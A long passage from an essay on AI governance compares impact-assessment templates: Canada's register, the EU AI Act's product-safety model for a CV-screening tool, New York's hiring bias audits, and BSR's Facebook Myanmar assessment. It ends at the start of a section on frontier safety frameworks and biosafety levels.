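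About 21% of the systems, or roughly 88, use personal information. The Canada Border Services Agency's Fuzzy Search, which helps flag high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. That number is exact and easy to check, but the register has almost nothing on how border officers review the flags or whether a flag obliges them to search someone. A traveller whom the software mistakes for someone else would probably care more about what officers do with a flag than about how many databases the software uses.

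The field for personal information banks is a clear example of a category carried over from privacy administration. Departments already keep these lists to comply with privacy rules, and including them took almost no extra work, so law and convenience could explain the field just as well as habit. The register is also an inventory, not a tool designed to assess harm. About 86% of its systems are for government employees, and many of these systems do tasks such as translating documents or searching files, which raise few of the concerns the impact assessment covers.

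That also makes it hard to judge how many assessments are missing. Das and colleagues found few completed assessments among the registered systems, and they cite a separate project that found public government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12. Assessments are compulsory only for federal systems that make or support administrative decisions about people, so these figures may overstate how often the procedure is neglected. A translation program, for example, doesn't need an assessment. The figures would be easier to interpret if each entry in the register stated whether the requirement applied.

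Whether a system counts as AI can matter more than the scoring rules. Since 2018 the immigration department has used a tool called Chinook, which condenses visa applications so officers can process them faster. Lawyers have complained that it leads to generic refusals that don't address the evidence. The department maintains that Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel, not AI, and that it makes no decisions. Chinook does not appear in the register under that name. Unlike the officers who read files through Chinook, the sorting software cannot refuse anyone, yet it has a published score and a peer review.

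## Product-safety certification as the model for the EU AI Act

Unlike Canada's form, which goes to the department that uses a system, the EU AI Act puts most of its duties on the company that makes one. European lawmakers took this arrangement from the rules for products such as toys and lifts. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) traced much of the draft's wording to a 2008 Decision on product safety, part of the New Legislative Framework. It also noted that market surveillance authorities, the draft's main enforcement bodies, are common in EU product law. But earlier laws in the framework protected health and safety, and *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that the AI Act added fundamental rights, such as equal treatment.

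### How a toy gets its CE mark

The EU has regulated products in this way since a 1985 Council resolution. By 2022 the framework consisted of 29 directives, most of which each covered a single type of product, according to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

One essential requirement for toys is that small children must not choke on them. A harmonised standard turns this into a test, which a toy fails if a part fits inside a cylinder about the size of a toddler's throat. Manufacturers don't have to use the standard, but those who do get a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume the toy meets the requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer tests the toy, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. Authorities can later take toys from shops, test them and order a recall.

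| Step | For a toy | For a high-risk AI system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Essential requirements | Small children must not choke on it | Articles 9 to 15: risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Harmonised standards | The small-parts cylinder | Article 40: standards that CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write at the Commission's request |
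| Conformity assessment | Usually the manufacturer's own tests | Article 43: the maker's own checks for most listed uses, an independent body for some biometric systems, and the product's existing procedure for AI inside regulated products |
| CE marking | On the toy or its packaging | Article 48: can be digital |
| Market surveillance | Samples from shops, recalls | Articles 72 to 74: monitoring by the maker, reports of serious incidents, powers for national authorities |

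Only "high-risk" systems go through these steps, and a system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is when the AI is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law covering that product requires an independent assessment. The second is when its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes scoring exams, judging creditworthiness and sorting CVs. The companion chatbot would normally qualify under neither, although the Act's separate bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people might apply in an extreme case. In a legal article on Annex III, Cabral argues that the Act has no adequate way of reviewing the list, which could leave people's rights exposed as the technology changes.

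### A CV-screening tool on its way to market

Under the EU AI Act, a company that wants to sell software that reads CVs and ranks applicants for warehouse jobs must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them as far as technically feasible, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must examine its training data for bias, keep technical documentation, make the tool log its activity, write instructions, and design the tool so that a recruiter can overrule it. It also needs a quality management system, which includes written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products.

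The company then checks its own work, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. No independent body has to review the tool before it goes on sale. The employer who buys it has the lighter duties of following the instructions, monitoring how the tool performs and keeping the logs.

The assessment depends largely on the tool's "intended purpose", the use that the maker specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This makes the assessment more precise. If the brochure describes the tool as ranking applicants for warehouse jobs in France, the maker has to consider the people who apply for those jobs, including people with foreign qualifications or long career breaks. The maker must also consider misuse that it could reasonably foresee, such as a recruiter rejecting the bottom half of the ranking without reading a CV. Wrongful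 rejection is one of the main risks here, but a privacy form could easily miss it if no data was leaked or excessively collected.

Assessing a tool for its intended purpose also means accepting the employer's decision to automate. The company doesn't have to ask whether a warehouse that gets 40 applications a month needs a ranking at all. Nor would it normally consider the combined effect if most warehouses in a region rented the same tool and rejected the same people.

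Article 9 makes this limit explicit by confining the maker's risk management to risks that the maker can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or technical information. A company can retrain a model that penalises career breaks, but it can't change a regional job market. The limit is fair to manufacturers, and lawmakers might have adopted it without any model from product law. It works well for toys because the manufacturer controls almost everything that could make a toy dangerous. But some of the harm from the CV tool comes from how many employers use it, and a private employer doesn't have to complete the FRIA that might pick this up.

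### Can a rights violation be an acceptable risk?

Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes the duty to judge whether residual risk is acceptable as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". In the best-known academic version of this concern, *The EU AI Act*, Lasmar Almada and Petit (2025) argue that the Act combines two traditions of EU law, product safety and fundamental rights, and that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between them.

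Two of the article's themes bear on borrowed templates. One is the "regulatory lens", the idea that the legal category lawmakers choose for a technology affects which of its problems they see. An earlier version of the article, by Almada and Petit (2022), listed "a mismatch between means and ends" instead of this theme. The other is institutional path dependence, in which existing institutions make some later choices much easier than others. Europe already had standards bodies, testing bodies and market surveillance authorities, so a law that used them needed fewer new institutions than one based on rights.

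*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) argues explicitly that the Act pays limited attention to rights because it is primarily product-safety regulation. It credits the European Parliament with adding the FRIA to a proposal that had failed to build rights into its treatment of risk. This supports the borrowing claim, since the assessment had to come from outside the product template. But the Act's legal basis is a serious rival explanation. The Act rests on Article 114 of the EU treaty, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to improve its internal market. Lawmakers who rely on that power have a good reason to write a law about goods crossing borders, whatever template they prefer.

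Critics often distinguish safety from rights by saying that a maker can reduce a safety risk to an acceptable level, whereas nobody may trade away a right. The CV tool shows where this is true. Suppose that 5,000 qualified men and 5,000 qualified women apply through it each year, and the company can choose between two versions. Version A wrongly rejects 5% of each group, or 500 people in total. Version B wrongly rejects 2% of the men (100) and 6% of the women (300), or 400 people in total.

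An engineer trying to minimise total injuries would choose version B. A discrimination lawyer would object that women now suffer three-quarters of the errors, and that sparing 150 men does not justify rejecting 50 more women. Safety engineers normally add up harms across people, but the total can hide the unequal treatment that equality law exists to prevent.

Still, European law allows some trade-offs between rights and other aims. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that under Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit on a right must be proportionate and must respect the essence of that right. An employer can sometimes justify a practice that disadvantages women if it has a legitimate aim and no milder way to achieve it. But the employer must justify the practice to a court, while under Article 9 of the AI Act the company that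 profits from the CV tool judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) identifies this problem in the draft Act, which required makers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The paper calls that test unworkable, especially if read narrowly, and prefers a standard of reasonableness that would make the value judgements visible. It also argues that regulators should give detailed guidance or take part in these judgements, and that people affected by the systems should have a say.

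### The case for a hybrid

Other scholars think the combination can work. *The EU AI Act and the challenge of protecting fundamental rights* treats "risk to fundamental rights" as a new concept that could extend the protection of rights by making it part of risk management. *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance* (2026) similarly argues that rights act as legal thresholds and trigger procedures throughout a system's life. In the CV case, the threat to equal treatment means the company has to examine its data before it rejects the first applicant. Discrimination law alone would usually leave that applicant to sue afterwards.

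The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that this definition is compatible with rights, because lawyers also weigh an interference with a right against its purpose. But it finds the definition limited, because multiplying probability by severity gives a small number for an extremely severe but extremely unlikely harm, while the Act treats various impacts as unacceptable whatever their probability.

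The Act's nine prohibitions address those impacts and include bans on social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The newest, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It bans outright the use of AI to make such material and the sale of systems intended for that purpose. But when a general image generator could foreseeably and reproducibly produce the material, its maker breaks the rule only if the generator lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, which is much closer to a product-safety test.

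The ban suggests that lawmakers can set firm limits on particular harms within the product format. The hybrid is weaker for the high-risk systems below those limits, because their makers need a way to grade how severe a harm to equality or dignity is. In 2024, *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* called designing such methods the "elephant in the room". The Catalan method is one attempt, but no harmonised standard yet defines when a risk to rights is acceptable.

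### Which requirements have a test?

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026. The two bodies announced an exceptional shortcut in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If national members approve a delayed draft at the public enquiry stage, the bodies can publish it without a final vote and leave the comments for the next version. A campaign group that notices a missing harm during the enquiry may therefore have to wait for that version to have it addressed.

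The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, appeared in July 2026. It has given a presumption of conformity since the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October, a date recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were still in development in October.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the main drafts and the articles they support. Most of the drafts were confidential when the paper was written, so the last two columns below are based on the Act's requirements, as applied to the CV tool, and not on the drafts' wording.

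| Requirement | Standard | What a tester could check | What somebody still has to decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Whether procedures and records exist | Whether the procedures produce a fair tool |
| Risk management (Article 9) | Draft 18228 | Whether the company listed risks and acted on them | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| Data and bias (Article 10) | Drafts 18284 and 18283 | Missing data; selection rates for different groups | Which groups to compare, and how large a gap to allow |
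| Logging, transparency, oversight (Articles 12 to 14) | Draft 18229-1 | Whether the tool keeps logs and has an override | Whether a busy recruiter really questions the ranking |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Draft 18229-2 | Error rates on test CVs | Which errors matter most, and how many are too many |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Draft 18282 | Resistance to known attacks | Which attackers to prepare for |

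Even accuracy, which sounds like the easiest of these to measure, involves a value judgment. If 100 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, a tool that rejects everyone is 90% accurate. A useful standard would have to specify whether rejecting a suitable applicant is worse than interviewing an unsuitable one. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) reports that European standards typically avoid hard normative questions like this.

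The plan to write general standards makes precise limits less likely. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), which examines the robustness requirement, cites advice from the Commission's research centre to write a few requirements for all sectors and add special ones only when strictly necessary. A standard that applies to both CV ranking and robot-assisted surgery can require a company to choose a suitable measure and explain the choice, but it can hardly set one error rate for both.

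Quality management probably came first because auditors have decades of practice at checking whether a company follows its own procedures. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) explains how it corresponds to ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, and to ISO/IEC 42001, its equivalent for AI. The new standard also covers environmental sustainability, consultation on fundamental rights and estimating the impact on affected people. But an auditor can much more easily confirm that a consultation took place than determine whether it changed the ranking.

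This order fits the idea that auditable requirements get attention first, but the difficulty of defining some requirements explains it about as well as the borrowed template does. Fair hiring, for example, would be hard to define in any kind of law. The product template does affect who decides, because it leaves the company that sells the tool to answer any question of values that the standards bodies avoid.

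### Models without an intended purpose

A large language model can rank CVs, write recipes and explain a tax form. The maker of a CV-ranking tool can describe one intended purpose, list the people affected and test the tool on them, but the developer of the underlying model can't. If the Act had treated every such model as high-risk because somebody might use it for hiring, a recipe app would have faced much the same regulatory burden as the CV tool. Leaving models out of the law would have made the maker of the CV tool answer for training data it had never seen.

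The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk and had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and Parliament added one during negotiations, and it has applied since August 2025. The Act therefore regulates systems according to the risks of their use and models according to their capabilities. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a developer uses more than 10^25 calculations (floating-point operations) in training. The Commission can designate others.

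This split produces what Nannini and colleagues call two distinct regulatory objects. If the CV company builds its tool on a rented model, the model's developer is responsible for the model under one chapter and the CV company for the tool under another. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models. It points their developers to a Code of Practice instead, but following the Code gives them no presumption of conformity. So for the most widely used AI models, lawmakers left out the first steps of the product template, where a stated purpose determines which risks a maker has to test for. This counts against the strongest version of path dependence, because lawmakers were able to depart from the template once it clearly didn't fit.

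Product law is also becoming a worse fit for AI systems. It relies on the product sold staying close to the one its maker assessed, but a recruitment agent that ranks applicants, arranges interviews and sends rejections may change its behaviour as it learns from the results. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

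### The law after the 2026 amendments

The AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The new start date is 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as CV screening and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets it keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Our CV company could launch in November 2027 and keep selling the tool to private employers without a CE mark. It would also have a reason to put off a major redesign, even one that made the ranking fairer.

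The Omnibus also narrowed the scope. AI now has a "safety function" only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger has a safety function, but software that shortens queues by choosing where the lift waits does not. The maker's stated purpose therefore matters even more. An AI voice in a doll, sold purely as entertainment, has no safety function by this test, even if a child becomes dependent on it.

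Machinery is now largely outside the Act. The Commission must add comparable AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028, so the protection should continue under that law. The Commission can also limit particular duties under the Act for other products whose own laws protect people equally well.

BEUC's *Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed* (2026), a statement from the European consumers' organisation, warned in March that Parliament's version could remove toys, smartwatches and medical devices from the Act's direct scope. The final law did not go that far, and the Act still applies directly to medical devices. The warning remains relevant to toys and smartwatches whose AI serves only convenience or entertainment. FRA's *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), by the EU's rights agency, had already concluded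 from interviews with developers, sellers and users that the Act's broad definitions could create loopholes.

Some critics wanted the amendments to cut more. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly delayed the requirements.

People harmed by AI systems gained little from the debate. In *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them* (March 2026), Lazaro Cabrera and Maier of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a campaign group, wrote that none of the proposals then under discussion strengthened the routes to a remedy. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority under the Act, but the authority doesn't have to investigate or even reply. That may be tolerable for a faulty toy, because one recall protects every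 child. But an applicant wrongly rejected by the CV tool also wants the application reconsidered. The applicant would have to use other laws for that, such as equality law, under which the employer must disprove discrimination once the applicant has established a preliminary case. The CV company's logs and technical documentation could help establish that case, if the applicant can obtain them.

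## What assessments miss when checked against other evidence

The CV company's records can help a rejected applicant only if someone at the company recorded the harm. To find what assessments miss, researchers need other evidence, such as a UN investigation, a legal settlement or a second method applied to the same system. Researchers have made few of these comparisons, and most are small.

### A rights assessment without the refugees

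In 2018 Facebook commissioned the consultancy BSR to assess how the company affected human rights in Myanmar. Military officials and nationalist groups had used the platform to stir up hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and about 650,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh. Metcalf and colleagues argue that BSR faithfully followed its list of rights but left out the refugee crisis that had made the study necessary.

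BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) supports them. Its 61 pages contain nothing about refugees or displacement. It mentions genocide twice, once when praising Facebook's ban on senior military officials and once when suggesting that Facebook tell victims about their legal options. The chapter on Myanmar covers the country's jade, gems and income per head. It also notes a UN mission's conclusion that serious international crimes had taken place, and refers readers to other organisations' publications for more on the violence.

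BSR probably left out the refugees because of the study's scope, not its list of rights. It started from the main human rights treaties and declarations, including the Universal Declaration, which covers exile and the right to return to one's country. It then chose seven priorities, including security, where it rated hate speech and incitement to violence as highly likely and warned that lives were at risk. But BSR stated that it was not on a fact-finding mission and that its priority impacts were "focused on the future, rather than the past". An assessor using the same list but told to examine what had already happened could hardly have missed the refugees.

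BSR's framework, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, had more influence on how BSR assigned blame. Under the Principles, a company that causes or contributes to a harm should help to remedy it. A company that is only linked to the harm through its products doesn't have to provide the remedy itself. BSR decided that Facebook was only linked to hate speech, even when it left the posts online, because users wrote them. Yet it decided that Facebook contributes to violations of free expression when it removes harmless posts by mistake.

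Most of the seven security risks that BSR lists concern posts or accounts that Facebook might fail to find and remove. None concerns how the News Feed ranks posts, although BSR describes the ranking elsewhere. If the ranking showed hateful posts to more people, Facebook was contributing to the harm through its own design. BSR did recommend research into how hate speech spreads on the platform, which might have settled whether this was happening. The Principles would have allowed BSR to list ranking as a risk, so leaving it out was BSR's judgement, in a study that Facebook paid for and commented on but did not control. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a review on an international law blog, credits BSR with covering the issues broadly but argues that it avoided the difficult questions that the UN mission had raised.

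Facebook might have learned little new from a better form. BSR reports that civil society groups had been raising concerns with the company since 2012. Metcalf and colleagues give the assessment part of the credit for Facebook's removal of military accounts, but the company banned 20 individuals and organisations in August 2018, while BSR was still working on the assessment, so public pressure probably mattered more.

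In its response, Facebook (2018) agreed that it should publish more enforcement data and reported acting on about 64,000 pieces of content in the third quarter. According to an earlier figure quoted by BSR, Facebook had itself found 52% of the hate speech it removed, up from 13% six months before. These numbers are easy to compare between quarters, but they leave out the posts that nobody found. If Facebook removed 100 hateful posts and had found 52 of them itself, the number still online could be 50 or 5,000.

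### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is much narrower than a list of human rights. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides it by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If the tool scores applicants, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scored above the median. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

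For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers as a job seeker would. The students found audits from 18 employers (5%) and the compulsory notices to applicants from 13 (3%). The rest were not necessarily breaking the law, since some may not have used a tool the law covers, and others may have posted the audit somewhere obscure or sent the notice by email. An employer can also decide that its tool is out of scope, because the law applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in the decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions. A program rented by two companies might therefore need an audit only at the one that gives it more weight. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell an employer that obeys the law from one that ignores it.

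Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers avoided the tools altogether, which would also explain some of the missing audits. But enforcement was poor too, and no change to the formula would fix that. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city's consumer agency, which enforces the law. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and the agency's compliance reviews inaccurate. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), an online guide for employers, reports that among 32 companies, the city had found one problem and the state's auditors found 17 potential ones. The comptroller's announcement, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds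 that the agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing.

The audits that employers publish look reassuring. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wright and colleagues found 13 different audit reports containing 386 ratios, 96% of them above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with bad results may not be publishing them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports the researchers' explanation that lawyers may consider it safer to break the city's law than to publish evidence for a discrimination suit. The highest fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost far more.

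Even if every employer obeyed Local Law 144, the audits it requires would miss a lot. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination, reached its first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in a case about software that automatically rejected older applicants. An auditor who followed Local Law 144 exactly would have reported how that software treated men, women and racial groups, but not how it treated different age groups.

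The law takes its groups from a form on which employers already report their workers' sex and race to the EEOC. That form doesn't cover age, disability or pregnancy, and the city's law leaves them out too. Federal law forbids discrimination on all three grounds, so the borrowed list explains the omission better than a lack of legal protection would. Gerchick and colleagues cite a study of the public comments on the city's law, which found that industry pressure also helped to keep these characteristics out. Another reason may be that employers are less likely to have records of applicants' disabilities than of their sex.

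The ratio can mislead even for the groups it covers. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits, every one they knew of from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found that many applicants' sex or race was missing. Suppose 600 applicants state their sex, and a tool selects 150 of the 300 men (50%) and 129 of the 300 women (43%). The ratio is 0.86. Another 400 applicants leave the question blank, and the tool selects 120 of the 200 men and 60 of the 200 women among them. Across all 1,000 applicants, the tool selects 54% of the men and 37.8% of the women, so the ratio is 0.70. Gerchick and colleagues show that the audited tools' ratios could often fall below 0.8 after accounting for missing data. The published audits also had missing ratios for some small groups, especially Indigenous applicants.

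*Local Law 144* (2023), a paper on the law's formulas, uses invented and real data to examine a different weakness in audits of scoring tools. The audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may interview only the top scorers. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio is a perfect 1. The top 20 could still all be men, and if the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview.

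The ratio also doesn't measure whether a tool can identify good workers. Software that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 for every large group.

Some auditors accept that the legal minimum is too low. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by auditors who have published audits under the law, calls a purely mathematical view of bias insufficient. It argues that auditors should check how a company governs its system and assesses the risks before they trust the ratio. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that trims their company's broader method to fit the city's rules. This makes a compliant audit cheaper, but the law gives an employer no reason to pay for the broader one.

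| What readers of the published audits can't see | Main cause | Would stricter enforcement help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejections because of age, disability or pregnancy | The law's list of groups | No |
| Unequal treatment among the highest scorers | The use of the median | No |
| Unequal treatment of people who left questions blank | The formula and incomplete records | Only if the city demanded better records |
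| Bad results that employers withhold | Fear of lawsuits, weak enforcement | Yes |
| Tools that employers declare out of scope | Employers' discretion over the definition | Partly, if inspectors could check how much weight a tool carries |

Audits are also hard to compare over time. Gerchick and colleagues found that some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old results. The city has no central archive, and six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and extracting the data.

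### Three forms for the same chatbots

New York's auditors all use the same formula, so their results can't show what they would have found with a different one. The 2023 classroom study, *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, compared three forms. Teams of three or four students completed Canada's questionnaire, Microsoft's form or one from the US government's council of chief information officers. Before and after the 80-minute session, each student listed the three issues that the product's developers should address most carefully.

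Microsoft's form prompted students to consider stereotyping, and after the session five of the students who had used it named stereotyping, while nobody else did. Only the US government's form had a question about people under 18, and several students who had used it were worried about children. If about 13 students used each form and the five mentions of stereotyping had fallen at random, all five would have come from the Microsoft group about once in 390 tries. The real chance of a coincidence is higher, because teammates influenced one another and the researchers found the pattern afterwards, without a statistical test. Even so, the pattern is fairly direct evidence that a form's wording affects which harms assessors put first.

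The study is weaker evidence about which harms students notice at all. Each student could name only three issues, so a student who added stereotyping had to leave out another issue, which they may still have thought mattered. The study also had no comparison group that worked without a form. Half of the students changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent, but an hour of discussion might have caused that on its own.

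The value students chose as most urgent also depended on the product. Those who assessed the job-interview chatbot more often chose fairness, while those who assessed the general-purpose chatbot more often chose safety or human autonomy. Before they saw any form, several in the second group worried that users would rely on the chatbot too much. This counts against the strongest version of the borrowing claim, because it suggests that assessors can think of something like the companion chatbot's main harm without a form to prompt them.

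Some of the students' complaints probably reflect inexperience. They were unfamiliar with legal terms, and many found a one-paragraph description of the product too thin to work from. Experienced staff with a real product would have had less trouble. But one student objected that the Canadian form had no questions about accessibility or which groups might suffer most, and those questions would have been missing no matter who filled it in. Canada has since added questions about accessibility. Another student thought Microsoft's form didn't get beyond privacy and non-discrimination.

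### Methods from safety engineering

Safety engineers have formal methods for finding what could go wrong, and the methods differ in what counts as going wrong. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an assessor divides a system into parts or steps and lists the ways each could fail. The assessor scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to decide what to fix first. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the assessor starts with the losses to avoid and maps who or what controls each part of the system. The assessor then looks for control actions that could lead to a loss if they happen too early, too late or not at all, or last too long. Such a loss can occur even if every part works.

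An assessor using FMEA on the companion chatbot's notifications would find that the software might send a message twice or to the wrong teenager. The assessor could easily miss a message that arrives at one in the morning, as the product team intended, because nothing has failed. An assessor using STPA could list "a user loses sleep" as a loss and identify the same message as unsafe because of its timing. But STPA also depends on what the assessor thinks of at the start, since somebody has to include lost sleep in the list of losses.

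In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani and colleagues tried both methods on a text-to-image product. They looked at how developers prepare the training data, how they combine the model with others and how people use the result. Although neither method was designed for social or ethical harms, the researchers found a broad range of them, along with technical faults, by examining how the models, the users and the development teams affect one another. A test of the image model alone would not cover those interactions.

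This is good evidence that a method from an older field can reveal harms outside that field's usual concerns, provided the assessor applies it to the whole product. It can't show which method is better for AI, because the same researchers did both analyses and one could have informed the other. They were also specialists looking for social harms, and an engineer with a deadline might complete the same tables and find only the technical faults.

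### What people outside the organisation add

The most specific findings in BSR's assessment of Facebook came from interviews, not from the list of rights. BSR consulted about 60 people on two visits to Myanmar and in interviews with Facebook staff. It learned that most users there copied and pasted posts instead of using the "share" button, so copies could stay online after Facebook removed the original. Some phone shops set up customers' accounts, kept the passwords and used them for extortion. More than 90% of phones used a local font system called Zawgyi, which can't properly display text in the international standard, so many people couldn't read instructions written in that standard.

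A general form probably wouldn't include a question about fonts. But the findings from open interviews depend on whom the assessor meets. Several people urged Facebook to visit villages outside the two largest cities, and BSR describes no interviews with refugees in Bangladesh. BSR kept its interviewees' identities secret for their safety, so readers can't check who was missing.

Consultation also requires a lot of unpaid work from people who may have little time for it. One interviewee told BSR, "At times it feels as if Facebook has outsourced the job to us". BSR recommended that Facebook fund local organisations that help enforce its rules. That would be fairer to them, but it could make them less willing to criticise the company.

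Participants can also help decide which findings matter most. Bias audits usually examine high-stakes decisions such as hiring and child protection, and judge findings by the size of the gap between groups. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) samples everyday activities instead, and examines whether the type of activity and the size of the gap identify the cases people consider priorities. Suppose an AI agent gives two groups of users very different restaurant suggestions and slightly different advice about a sick child. An auditor with a fixed threshold might flag only the restaurant suggestions, while most parents would care more about the advice.

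Crowds also miss some harms, since few people will prioritise a rare harm they have never come across. Their judgements are most useful for harms they know from daily life, such as the waits that visa applicants complained about and the Canadian assessment hardly covered.

### Catalogues of known harms

Another way to check a template is to compare it with a published catalogue of harms. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) draws 14 categories from 167 papers on large general-purpose models and other generative AI, and sorts the effects into those on individuals, society and the natural environment.

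A New York hiring audit covers only part of this catalogue's bias and discrimination category. BSR's seven priorities cover much more of the harm to individuals and society, but no environmental harm. These gaps aren't necessarily faults, because New York's law is about hiring and BSR was not commissioned to study electricity use. A gap is a reason to check whether another assessment covers the harm, but it doesn't prove that the assessor overlooked it.

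The catalogue is not a neutral standard either. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues wrote it partly to counter what they see as too much attention to catastrophic risks. It also reflects what researchers had chosen to study. Many of the 167 papers deal with bias and discrimination, and fewer with people becoming too dependent on a system. If researchers and assessors both prefer harms they can measure, a form can match the catalogue closely and still miss harms that get little coverage in it.

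Complaints and court cases are a useful second check. The age-discrimination settlement exposed a gap in New York's audits. Comparing the audits with the catalogue would probably not have revealed it, because the audits do cover discrimination. But lawsuits are more likely to reveal harms that have an identifiable victim and a law to sue under. A teenager who has become attached to a chatbot may have no such law to use, unlike someone wrongly rejected for a job.

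## What the first frontier safety frameworks borrowed

Lawsuits and complaints reveal a harm only after someone has suffered it. In 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models began writing rules for disasters that had not yet happened, such as a model helping a terrorist make a biological weapon. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published the first of these frontier safety frameworks, adapting the biosafety levels that laboratories use.

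### How biosafety levels work

US laboratories have relied since 1984 on a government safety manual from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health. It defines four levels of precaution. Each level adds to the ones below it, according to ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), a guide by an association of biosafety professionals.

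| Level | What the laboratory handles | Some of the precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Microbes not known to consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Gloves, hand-washing, no eating |
| 2 | Microbes that cause human disease and pose a moderate risk | Limited access; protective cabinets for work that could splash |
| 3 | Microbes that can cause serious or lethal disease when people inhale them | Cabinets for all work with infectious material; inward airflow; two self-closing doors |
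| 4 | Exotic microbes that are often fatal and have no vaccine or treatment | Sealed rooms; air-supplied suits or fully enclosed cabinets; showers on the way out |

The biosafety level depends on both the microbe and the work being done with it. The US government's guide *Biosafety Levels* explains that staff might handle a microbe at level 2 for some purposes but need level 3 if the work sprays it into the air or produces it in bulk. CDC's *Biological Risk Assessment Process* tells assessors to go through an activity step by step, asking who does the work, where, and what could go wrong.

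Assessors start with plenty of evidence about known microbes. The manual summarises how each important microbe spreads, how it has infected laboratory workers and whether a vaccine exists. The editors revise these entries, and in the 2020 edition they moved most work with samples containing *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, a dangerous soil bacterium, to level 3. A microbe related to a known deadly one also belongs in level 4 if nobody knows how easily it spreads. Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, treats unknown dangers as small.

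### From microbes to models

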